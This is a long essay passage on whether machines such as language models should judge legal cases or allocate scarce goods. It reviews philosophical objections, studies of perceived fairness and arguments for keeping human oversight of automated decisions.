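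The researchers did not set out to test a real allocation system, their human participants were mostly from Western countries, and newer models may behave differently. Comparing one model with a crowd is also a little unfair, because a single doctor might be just as consistent, and consistency can be good for patients. But if 60 out of 100 doctors would choose one patient and 40 the other, a hundred hospitals using the same model might all choose the first, and patients like the second would never get a kidney.

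The missing coin flips matter more for Danaher's argument. Many people who flipped a coin presumably did so because they found the choice hard. A model that always gives a definite answer spares its users that difficulty, but it may do so by making a tragic choice look easy. Delegation would then be a form of denial, which Danaher considers the least attractive way of coping. A hospital could program an ordinary computer to toss a coin whenever two patients had nearly equal claims, but someone would first have to decide what counts as nearly equal.

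## Is anyone owed a human judge?

A machine that spares a doctor a painful choice helps the doctor, but the person being judged may have a separate claim to a human judge, even if the machine would decide better than any human. Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, fears that AI may one day reach fairer and more predictable outcomes than human judges and still make the law "inhuman", because AI has no conscious experience (Neilson, 2026, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*).

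Other Australian lawyers are asking related questions. Lawyers Weekly's *From AI to declining public trust* reports that Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, expects any review of AI in the courts to consider whether there is a point to having a human judge. Lee (2026), a judge of the Federal Court, thinks AI matters most for the questions it forces people to ask about their own judgement. Appleby (2026), who has studied judges and their regulation since 2012, takes up the subject in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

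Weizenbaum had a similar worry in 1976. Later writers have tried to specify what someone would lose by having a good machine decide their case instead of a human judge.

### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh sees little reason in principle to object to a good machine judge. He compares judges with doctors. If something diagnoses illness reliably, we should use it, however it works. Likewise, if a system reliably writes opinions that we consider sound, we should accept it as a judge. It would have to give reasons for its verdicts, because people would want to see them.

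He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. A computer and, say, ten average performers all do the same ten tasks. Ten experts then rate the work without knowing who did it. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average human, because it would replace an average human. A computer proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges, not the average trial judge.

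For questions of law, the experts would rate how persuasive each opinion is. Volokh argues that a program able to write a persuasive brief for either side could write the best opinion for each possible result and then choose the most persuasive. If an opinion persuades the experts, they have concluded that its result is right. He would start with a program that drafts opinions for human judges, and let it decide cases once judges regularly adopted its drafts. He is more worried about hackers than about objections in principle to computer judges.

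Persuasion is an odd measure of correctness. Suttle and Lillis found that the stronger of two advocates usually won, even though the study had assigned their sides at random. When the law is evenly balanced, two opinions with opposite results could both impress the panel, so a machine could pass the test even if there were no right answer. But the same is true of human judges. The test is a fair way to find out whether a machine gives reasons as well as they do, and anyone who still wants a human judge after a machine has passed it needs a different kind of argument.

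### Could the judge stand where the defendant stands?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for an objection to machine judges that would not weaken as the machines improved. They start from democratic equality. If citizens govern themselves, the people who decide cases should also be exposed to the effects of such decisions, and should in some meaningful sense be able to swap places with the people they judge. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god". They argue that because a machine cannot go to prison, its verdict would not be an act of self-rule, even if it made fewer mistakes than any jury.

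Their main example is the criminal jury. They admit that nobody invented juries for this reason, but think it is among the best reasons to keep them.

The best reply comes from Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He agrees that human judges should be able to change places with the people they judge, but only as a means to other ends, which a society with machine judges might secure in another way. For example, a human judge who might face the same penalty has a reason not to make it cruel. A machine has no such reason, but the legislators who set the penalties it imposes do, because it could judge them too. Citizens and lawmakers would then be the ones able to change places.

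This works only if lawmakers can imagine themselves as defendants. Few of Louisiana's legislators can have expected to need parole when they voted to allow hearings to be cancelled on the basis of a score. The same doubt applies to human judges. A wealthy judge of 65 is unlikely ever to stand trial for burglary, although she could. An American citizen who hears asylum cases will never need American asylum, so her role and the applicant's are not reversible. Either asylum hearings have always been illegitimate, or a decision can be legitimate without reversibility.

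The Canadian law professors Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen made the related argument that only a member of a community can judge it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers elsewhere that colonial courts had judges from outside the community. That shows outsiders can judge, but many people thought those courts unjust partly because outsiders ran them. Role reversal seems most important where the state punishes a citizen in the name of all citizens. It is compatible with fixed rules, since the people who make a rule can be subject to it. It also gives little reason to object to a computer that allocates livers or assesses taxes.

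### Compassion

Henry Thompson, whose 1999 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argued that we should not let a computer judge us unless it could consciously recognise that it shares in our humanity. Without that recognition, it would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for its decisions. He still recommended training, certifying and assessing computers for responsible work, as we do with people.

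Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, made a similar argument in June 2026. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that AI cannot empathise with people, "their failings and their follies". He thinks AI can help judges with the mass of documents in a complex fraud case, but he holds that a judge's impressions and emotional responses are important and that judging can never be impersonal.

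One reply is that we ask judges to put their sympathies aside. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* includes "emotional discipline" among the qualities people want in a judge. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a judge can try to understand what it was like to be a frightened 19-year-old with a knife without wanting him to win. In practice, though, understanding and sympathy are hard to separate, as the war-crimes experiment showed when federal judges favoured the more likeable defendant.

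Whether anyone is owed a human judge also depends on what empathy is for. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, comments on an essay of that name by the writer Zoe McCallum, who prefers a machine because it would get the law right and the time of day would not affect its decisions. Downes agrees that people are much more biased than AI, but thinks people sense countless variations in human behaviour that they could never name. If he is right, a machine will miss facts that a person would notice, and its decisions will be worse. This objection is about accuracy, so research could test it. Much of what Sumption values in empathy may also be a matter of accuracy.

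The objection is independent of accuracy only if people are owed compassion even when it makes no difference to the result. Suppose a board member who is sorry refuses parole to one prisoner, and a machine refuses it to another with the same record for the same good reasons. The first prisoner may find the refusal easier to bear, and it is worth something to know that someone understood how it would affect him. But if the board member had been tired and felt nothing, the prisoner could not have appealed on that ground. At most, then, he is owed a judge who is capable of compassion, and nobody can make sure that such a judge feels any.

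If people had a strict right to compassion, many human procedures would also violate it. Officials often refuse benefits to people they have never met. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges usually decided before they had seen the defendant. Few people expect compassion over a parking fine. The demand is more plausible when someone may spend years in prison, but even then, if the legislature has fixed a mandatory sentence, the judge cannot reduce it out of compassion.

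### Mercy and doubt

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) combine the two objections. They argue that judges who could change places with the defendant are more willing to show mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

One reason to believe the last claim is that people usually understand mercy as a gift. A program could take a third off the sentence of every defendant with small children, but each of them would then be entitled to the reduction, which would make it another rule rather than a gift. A machine could also make exceptions that no rule required, but these exceptions would look more like errors or lotteries than mercy unless the machine had some grasp of why this person deserved one.

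The reply is that defendants may do better under the rule. If a judge's mercy is a gift, nobody has a right to it, and it may go to people who remind him of his own sons. A parent who cannot charm the judge would prefer the automatic third. But the rule will miss someone whose hardship nobody foresaw, and legal systems kept mercy for such cases. A state could preserve some mercy by using a machine for sentencing and leaving pardons to a person.

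Chakravarti (2026), who studies juries, is more concerned in *AI is showing up in court cases* with how judging affects those who do it. She contrasts jurors with the AI judge in the 2026 film *Mercy*, which gives a policeman 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92% or die. She argues that a machine deals only with how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must also ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. Jurors also feel the weight of possibly hurting an innocent person, which she thinks is an essential part of judging.

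A machine can be cautious without feeling anguish. In the mock-jury study by Sun and colleagues, language models seemed to have a higher threshold of proof for voting to convict than people did. If the point of anguish is to protect the innocent, a high threshold might protect them better. Chakravarti's argument is stronger as a claim about the public. When twelve citizens have to live with each conviction, a community has some idea of the harm its punishments do. The community might convict people more readily if doing so troubled nobody.

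Others have looked for wider losses of this kind. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, predict that AI judges will lead people to want less "equitable justice", which relies on moral discretion, and more "codified justice", which emphasizes standard treatment. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, for whom morality depends on learning to see other people justly. Van Grunsven argues that law can help a society learn to do this, and that AI judging disrupts the process. Paar (2026) thinks AI judges would require a radical rethinking of the judiciary's role in a democracy. Nobody has yet had AI courts for long enough to test these predictions. If they are right, everyone would bear the loss, and the defendant would have no special claim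 to prevent it.

### The syntax monster

People often object that a computer only manipulates symbols and does not understand its own verdict. In the best-known version, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer messages in Chinese. The answers may be perfect, but the person understands none of them, and Searle thought a computer was in the same position.

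In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a verdict needs reasons, without relying on Searle. He is willing to grant that the machine understands every word it writes, but he objects to the basis of its decision.

He imagines two judges. The first, a Martian borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knows the position of every particle and can calculate what ink a court's printer would have put on the page if a human had presided. The second, a "syntax monster", knows every statistical pattern in existing texts and can work out the same ruling, word for word. Suppose each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. An honest answer from the Martian would be about particles, and one from the monster would be about patterns of words. Neither would offer a justification for making Tom pay, as a human judge would, even if the human's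 reasons were bad.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every AI system built from data resembles the monster, however accurate it becomes, because it works by correlation. This matters in court because courts make demands on people, and those people are entitled to a reason. It would not matter if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts share prices, since those forecasts rest on correlations too, or if a newspaper printed the monster's version of a critic's book review.

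Volokh anticipated part of this by requiring an AI judge to give reasons supporting its decision, not to explain how it reached it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that in many cases there is no right result until a court has decided. The ruling's authority then comes partly from how the court reached it, and a machine's ruling would lack that authority even if the machine added good reasons afterwards. Having a human judge reconsider every case from the beginning would solve the problem, but the machine would then serve no purpose.

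The argument is aimed at exactly the cases where the objectivity argument is weakest, those without an agreed answer. One difficulty is that human judges may not decide for the reasons they give either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this would make human courts faulty too, but would not justify using a machine. But then the argument gives no reason to prefer a human judge. In the war-crimes appeal, the defendant's character affected the federal judges' decisions, while precedent affected GPT-4o's. If the basis of a decision is whatever makes a difference to it, the model came closer than the judges to deciding on legal grounds.

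Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that responding to a precedent is different from deciding because of it, since a thermostat responds to cold without having a reason to. That is fair, but he would then need to explain what more a judge does and why no system that learns from correlations could come to do it. Law students also learn partly by imitating old opinions, and we can't tell how someone decides now just from how they learned.

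The other difficulty is deciding which machines the argument covers. Traffic lights and breathalysers have no reasons for their outputs, and nobody minds. Ebrahimi Afrouzi explains that the law requires drivers to stop at a red light, and the light is only part of that requirement. By the same logic, Louisiana's law bars anyone with a moderate score from getting a hearing, and TIGER is only part of that rule. His argument would then not apply to Calvin Alexander's case, although he believes it does apply to payment orders that judges copy from software. It also would not apply if a legislature enacted that the loser of a lawsuit is whoever a language model names. He might answer that a breath test measures one fact lawmakers have reason to consider, whereas the model would decide the whole case, but risk scores fall somewhere between the two.

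Juries trouble him more, because they give no reasons and their members may have voted the same way on different grounds. He suggests that juries settle only facts, as an economist does, or that each juror has a private reason. He is not sure either reply works, and is willing to limit his argument to trials without a jury. If juries do settle only facts, a machine could replace them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think the jury is where a human matters most. Neither argument covers a whole criminal trial, so someone who wants humans throughout needs both.

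Ebrahimi Afrouzi also has to answer people who cannot get a hearing at all. He says that courts are slow because they are underfunded, which is a political choice, and that we need not choose between backlogs and machines. This is true of a country as a whole, but a litigant in Pakistan, where judges are scarce, can't make the courts faster this year. She might accept a verdict without the right kind of basis rather than wait.

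### A person or an instance

When Alexander lost his chance at a hearing, the score had grouped him with people who had similar records and left out what he had done to change. Many people think this is disrespectful even when the score is accurate. Each of us can act differently from others with the same past, and predicting our conduct from theirs with a formula seems to deny this. Solove and Matsumi similarly think that human lives are much harder to reduce to numbers than the weather. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a study whose title quotes a complaint that a score is "reducing a human being to a percentage". Huq also cites a public concern that scores for predicting child abuse overlook a parent's effort to turn a life around.

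But a human judge also treats people as instances of a pattern. A parole board member who trusts a prisoner because he has a job waiting is relying on what she knows of other prisoners who had jobs waiting. Without such generalisations she could not predict what he will do. She may use more facts than the formula, or notice an unusual one, but this only makes the pattern more detailed.

The objection is much stronger when a court is deciding what someone has already done. Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert, but 100 bought tickets and the rest climbed the fence. The police arrest one person at random. There is a 90% chance that he climbed the fence, yet most people would refuse to convict him on that alone. If the court convicted all 1,000 on the same basis, it would punish 100 people who had paid. A witness who said she saw him climb the fence might be right no more than 90% of the time,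 but her evidence would be about him in particular.

A human judge who convicted on the ticket figures would wrong the defendant as much as a machine would, and either could be told to require evidence about the individual. This objection is therefore to a kind of evidence, and it gives no reason to prefer a human. It applies to guilt and to punishment for past acts. It can't apply in the same way to bail or to the allocation of livers, because those decisions are about the future and any judge has to generalise. If it applied everywhere, it would rule out age limits for driving, which treat every 15-year-old as if they were average.

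Alexander most clearly lacked a chance to add something the score had left out. That might be a fact like the broken leg in Meehl's example, or just an account of what he had learned. A rule could guarantee everyone that chance, and a language model could take the statement and weigh it. If that still seems inadequate, it is probably because people want recognition from another person, which is part of the argument about compassion.

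### Huq's alternative

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found no general justification for a right to a human decision. He examined four possible grounds: that machines are less accurate overall, that people should be able to take part and give or hear reasons, that the state should treat each case individually, and that machine decisions harm others. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets his argument as a call to insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

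One of Huq's examples shows how a preference for human decisions can harm people. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city abandoned the tool and went back to human decisions. It then found far fewer defective pipes, and the people harmed most were those still drinking from bad pipes. Objections about punishment or respect had little to do with this case, since nobody was on trial.

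Another of his examples is harder for his own proposal to handle. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing help because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody found the error until "one conscientious human being" took the trouble to look. A tool that is accurate on average can still be wrong about her. A right to a well-calibrated tool would protect people like Taylor as a group by keeping such mistakes rare, but she needed someone to correct the mistake in her own case.

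In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq argues against relying on individual appeals. If mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's low grades, human examiners may raise grades that were correct. Suppose a formula grades 1,000 students and marks 50 of them too low. Ten of the 50 appeal and get the right grade, but 30 students with correct grades also appeal and have them raised. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 50 − 10 + 30 = 70. Huq therefore wants reviews to consider how the tool performs overall and whether it can be improved, as well as single cases.

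The arithmetic depends on who appeals and how good the examiners are. An appeal limited to plain mistakes of fact, such as a false match with another person's record, would have helped Taylor and given wealthy parents far fewer grounds for appeal. This fits Huq's observation that people who claim a right to a human decision are really arguing about when humans should be involved, since people design and supervise every machine.

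It is also unclear what "well-calibrated" should require. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if about 30% of the people it rates at 30% go on to offend, and so on for other ratings. COMPAS came close to a related standard for both races and still had very unequal error rates. Huq intends his right to address discrimination too, so it must require more than statistical calibration, but whoever enforces it would have to choose between the conflicting definitions of fairness.

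Huq proposed machines only for frequent decisions with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare, hiring and bail, and thought this excluded many civil and criminal trials. But he was writing in 2020 and based this limit on what predictive tools could do. Language models can now read the file of a case unlike any before it, so the technical limit is now a weaker reason to exclude trials. Anyone who wants to keep machines out of trials has to rely on the moral arguments, which are strongest for criminal guilt and punishment.

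If a human judge is owed to the person judged, that person should be able to decline one, as McCallum apparently would. European law already gives people a limited right to refuse a fully automated decision, and this would be the reverse. A court that offered the choice would have to do so before assigning a judge, or asylum seekers would choose the computer only when they drew a strict judge. But if van Grunsven is right that human judging helps a whole society to see people better, a defendant who waived it would be giving up a benefit that belongs partly to others.

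## Do people accept a machine's verdict as fair?

Letting defendants choose between a human judge and a computer would show which they prefer, but most courts will not offer that choice. A machine's ruling would therefore have to be acceptable to people who lost and never asked for a machine to decide their case. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, infer that people who see a computer as an unfair judge may be less willing to obey even its good decisions.

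### John Smith loses his case

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 Americans to each read one of 24 versions of a story about a 25-year-old called John Smith and rate the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Smith either wants a $2,500 refund for a camera with a smudged lens, asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or faces 5 to 15 years in prison because a bank teller died of a heart attack when he robbed her. The versions also differ in whether a human or an algorithm decides, whether there is a hearing, and whether the reasoning is easy to follow or too complex to describe. Smith loses in all of them.

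At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The easy-to-follow decisions used a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points. The gap between the algorithm and the human did not differ significantly across the three cases, even though one had a camera at stake and another ten years in prison.

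A second experiment, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail case. This time the gap was 0.58 points, and a hearing and an interpretable decision again added about 0.3 each. An algorithm that offered both was therefore rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

Offsetting works only if the human judge does not make the same improvements. The average ratings for the bail case, calculated from the published regression results, were:

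| | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to interpret | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision easy to interpret | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing improved the perceived fairness of the human judge at least as much as that of the algorithm, so the gap was no smaller when both held one. It looks slightly larger, but that could be chance. If a state can afford proper hearings before human judges, people will probably think those fairer than an algorithm's. Using a hearing to offset the gap matters more where human judges barely hear anyone, as in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

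The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. In the first experiment, an algorithm in the bail case got an average rating of about 4.2, while a human arbitrator in the camera case got 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though they did not set out to test this.

They also asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether it understood John's point of view, and whether John felt he had a good chance to speak. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the bail case, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and the chance to speak for 2%. If these figures are right, most people's doubts about machine judges are more about accuracy and thoroughness than empathy, and evidence that a machine decides well could remove much of the gap.

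The estimates depend on the untestable assumption that people who thought the judge was accurate did not also differ from the others in some way that affected their fairness ratings. Participants had read that both the judge and the algorithm could predict John's behaviour very accurately. They evidently believed this less readily of the algorithm, so they might not believe published accuracy figures either.

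### Should a machine decide at all?

People may think a machine's procedure fairly decent and still object to letting it decide. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked 241 people whether it was appropriate for a supercomputer called CompNet, or for a state committee, to make parole decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the committee scored 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. The description may have contributed to this result, because participants read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, but that government agencies used CompNet for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making".

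People still objected when the machine's decision turned out well. In another study, participants read about a child with a damaged spinal cord who had an operation that might cure him but had a 5% chance of killing him. The operation succeeded. Participants rated it more acceptable for a doctor to have made the decision (3.43) than for a computer (2.71). However, a single success is weak evidence that the decision-maker is reliable.

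Bigman and Gray think people object partly because they see machines as lacking a full mind. Participants thought CompNet had some ability to think and plan but almost none to feel. Both beliefs helped explain the objection in most of the studies, but only the belief about thinking did in the study where the operation succeeded, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues found. When Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people were not significantly more willing to let it decide.

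Showing that the computer was more successful worked much better. When a doctor and a computer both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer and 28% chose the doctor, who was five times as likely to fail.

Many people would prefer a human to decide with a computer's advice. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide this way, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide alone. But bail judges who had such advice often lost much of its benefit by overriding it.

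People may also dislike the decisions they expect a machine to make. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected artificial advisers to be more willing than humans to judge an act by its total consequences, and they distrusted advisers who judged this way. Someone who rejects a machine judge for this reason might accept one that she knew would respect individual rights.

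### Enforcing rules and making them

In some roles, people prefer the machine. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that had promised to behave ethically but could make more money by cutting corners. Either an AI or an executive checked that the company kept its promise. People were somewhat more willing to buy the company's running shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for the executive). In a similar study about a bank, participants suspected the AI of ulterior motives much less than they suspected the executive.

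These participants' reasoning was much like the argument from objectivity. But the bank paid its executives according to its profits, so participants had good reason to suspect them. Court judges seldom gain money from their rulings, so people may see less advantage in replacing them.

In the last study, 302 people rated whether an AI or a human would bring about more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average answer was 46.9 when the job was to enforce labour standards that the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. On average, people leaned toward the human for both jobs, but only slightly for enforcement. Contested decisions usually resemble the second job more than the first, because the standards themselves are often in dispute.

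### Acceptance without fairness

People can think a procedure is fair when it isn't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that designers could hold long hearings that never change the result, or give reassuring but false explanations. In their own study, John lost with or without a hearing, and participants who read about the hearing could not know whether his words had made any difference, but the hearing still raised their ratings. An inspector could test whether a person's statement affects a real machine's decision by changing only the statement.

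People can also be too forgiving of machines. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first screening rated them lower than men. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' outrage averaged 73 when a human had done the screening and 61 when an algorithm had. They saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, which seemed to explain the difference. The result held, though less strongly, in a British sample of 1,503 people. Participants were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated.

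Some of this leniency is reasonable, because an algorithm has no ill will toward women. But the women lose the same jobs either way, and people who are less outraged are presumably less likely to demand change. A court that replaced a prejudiced judge with an equally biased computer might receive fewer complaints without being any fairer.

This finding is not entirely secure. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. People's reactions may depend on details of the case that nobody has yet identified.

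Giving reasons can also lead people to accept a bad answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard someone else's answer, which went against the usual view in 12 of the dilemmas. This answer came either from a group of people on a video call, who were in on the experiment, or from recordings that participants believed were an AI. The supposed AI gave its answer either without explanation or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

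When the AI gave reasons, it swayed people about as much as the human group did, but it swayed them much less when it gave none. People who heard the human group gave one answer aloud and a different one on their private form in 56% of cases, compared with under 3% for people who heard the AI. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds and not only what they were willing to say in front of others.

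Each group had only about 40 people. No group heard the same justifications from humans, so people may have found them persuasive regardless of who gave them. Still, a sentence or two was enough to move people toward answers that most would normally reject. A language model can write a far more polished opinion, which could convince a losing party even if she should have won.

### Is the aversion a bias?

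The legal scholar Andrew Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people's distrust of machines is itself a harmful bias. Like Coglianese and Lai, he objects to holding algorithms to a standard of perfection. He notes that Arizona's governor stopped Uber's trials of self-driving cars after one of the cars killed a pedestrian, but announced no special measures in response to the 1,010 deaths in crashes with human drivers on the state's roads in 2018. Woods also cites studies in which patients preferred a human doctor even after hearing that the machine was more effective.

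The Arizona figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were very few self-driving cars and a fair comparison would count deaths per mile. Woods does compare crashes per mile. Tesla reports one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous software on, while the average for American cars is one every 492,000 miles. But drivers may use the software mostly where driving is easy.

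His general point still applies to courts. If the New York bail estimates are right, courts using a model could jail far fewer people with no more missed court dates, and some defendants are in jail because the public is uncomfortable with machines. Woods accepts that badly designed algorithms can worsen discrimination. He also accepts that patients may gain from a doctor's warmth, so he would count some of the benefits of human contact when comparing people with machines.

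The usual reply is that a court works partly because people see it as legitimate. A patient's distrust of a machine doesn't make its diagnosis less correct, but if people distrust a court, losers may stop paying what they owe and neighbours may settle their quarrels themselves. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further. He thought the chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments is what distinguishes adjudication, so anything that makes this participation meaningless damages adjudication itself.

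This is a good reason to count public distrust against using machines, but it does not show that distrust should always decide the matter. If people had refused to obey women judges, the right response would have been to change their minds, not to keep women off the bench. A defender of machines could say the same about distrust that rests on false beliefs about accuracy. The comparison fails if people are right to want a human judge, and we cannot learn from opinion surveys whether they are.

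### What real losers might do

Nobody in these experiments lost a case. Chen and colleagues' participants read about John Smith and guessed whether he felt heard. A man who was actually in jail would know if the algorithm had his record wrong and what he would have said to correct it. He might resent the machine more than an onlooker does, or he might find it easier to accept a loss that didn't result from personal dislike.

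The experiments also measured opinions rather than conduct, so we can't infer from a gap of half a point on a seven-point scale how many more people would ignore a fine or miss a court date. The ratings may be out of date too. People who imagined a hearing before a computer in 2020 had probably never talked with a computer that could follow an argument. Those who have since used language models may trust such a hearing more, or they may trust it less because they have seen the models make mistakes.

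A court could test this by randomly assigning real small claims to a human or a computer, then comparing how many losers paid on time and how many appealed. It would also have to ask the people who did not appeal why, because some would have accepted the verdict as fair, while others would have thought it wrong but been unable to afford a challenge.

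## Where should the line be drawn, and where do institutions draw it now?

A court that tested a computer on small claims would soon have to decide which cases computers should never handle before extending its use. In 1979 Moor looked for a general rule for identifying such cases. He examined three "dubious maxims" that sound sensible and found a counterexample to each.

### Three rules that fail

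The maxim that computers should never make a decision that humans want to make is too strict, though Moor saw its appeal. A computer that told us each morning which shoe to put on first would make life worse, however competent it was. But people may also want to keep making certain medical decisions after a computer has become far better at them. That wish is not a good enough reason to let them if many people would die as a result.

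The examples differ in who can be harmed. A person who chooses his own shoes harms nobody else, while a doctor who insists on making a diagnosis may harm the patient. Judges also decide for other people, so their wish to go on judging counts for little.

Another maxim is that computers should never make a decision that humans can make more competently. Moor answered that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so dull or dangerous that it would be better to accept slightly worse decisions than to make people do it. This argument is harder to apply to judging, because if a parole board used a less accurate machine to avoid tedious files, prisoners would suffer from the additional errors. The maxim may still fail where judges are so scarce that people wait a long time for any decision.

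The last maxim is that computers should never make a decision that humans cannot override. Moor imagined a world where computers drove cars much more safely than people did, but accidents soared whenever passengers took over. It would then be right to stop passengers from taking over. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied resemble these passengers, since nine in ten did worse by overriding the formula. But the other tenth did better, and bail is unusual among legal decisions because its results, like car crashes, can be counted.

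Moor concluded that no such rule holds everywhere. We should ask in each situation whether a computer would serve our goals better than a person, and the answer may change as computers improve.

### The limit on goals and values

His one exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. He meant values such as human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge every other decision by these values and have nothing further to judge them by. If a computer decided that the welfare of computers mattered more than ours, we could not appeal to a higher goal to show it was wrong.

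Moor thought this would not restrict computers much, because people rarely change their basic values. But they change their priorities among those values more often. Almost everyone who argues about parole cares about both liberty and safety, and they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. If the limit covers priorities, a computer may apply a cut-off that people have chosen but may not choose it. That could allow a fixed formula but not a language model told to do justice in each case, because the model would have to set the priorities itself. So the limit restricts computers a good deal in contested decisions, even if it doesn't affect most others.

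The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson doubts that anyone can keep to this line. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, suggests that computers cannot be kept away from values because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision making. The British liver score illustrates this. People chose its goal, but its five-year limit, a technical detail, helped to put older patients ahead of younger ones without anyone having to choose that priority.

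Moor could answer that people chose the five-year limit, so the priority was still a human decision, though perhaps an unintended one. This answer works less well for a language model. GPT-5 always recommended breaking a contract when that would be profitable, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly ever did. A court that adopted either model would take on a view about promises that no legislature had chosen, and it might not know this until someone compared the models.

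If Johnson is right, Moor's limit is more useful as a duty than as a boundary. People would have to find out which priorities a machine is applying and keep the power to change them. Moor himself believed in a similar continuing duty. He argued that because computers are not persons and nobody can sue them, people must keep asking how competent a machine is, what evidence shows this, and why it is better than a person for the job. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking. He also thought that people could dehumanise a society by wrongly withholding decisions from computers, as well as by wrongly handing them over.

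### Oversight without overrides

Some oversight is possible even if nobody can overrule the machine in a particular case. As Kuflik argued in *Computers in control* (1999), people can reasonably defer to an expert, human or machine, but they cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight". They must check at least periodically that the expert is doing what they authorised it to do, and withdraw the authority if it isn't. In Moor's example, a passenger could not seize the wheel of the car, but a public body could examine the crash records every year and take the cars off the road if necessary.

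Reviewers could check bail decisions by counting missed court dates, but for sentencing they would have to read a sample of the machine's decisions and judge whether they agreed. If the reviewers differed as much as the candidates in the Polish exam, 46% of them would still disagree with a machine that chose the most popular punishment. Such a review might catch a large error, such as life sentences for shoplifting, but not a machine that had become a little too harsh.

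Kuflik adds that our own errors become larger if we rely on computers so much that we lose touch with the experience behind their programming. If a court left sentencing to a machine for 20 years, few of the people reviewing the machine's decisions would ever have sentenced anyone. As a precaution, human judges could decide a random share of cases without seeing the machine's answer. That would keep them in practice and give reviewers a comparison, though defendants might complain about being assigned to a human or a machine at random.

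He also argues that it can matter who does something, even if a computer would do it more reliably. We would not want a machine to choose a present for a close friend or solve the daily crossword for us. Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, develops a similar thought about art, conversation and work. The value of many goods depends partly on how people produce them. We need to help meet our own needs and one another's, so a machine that supplies everything may be of doubtful benefit.

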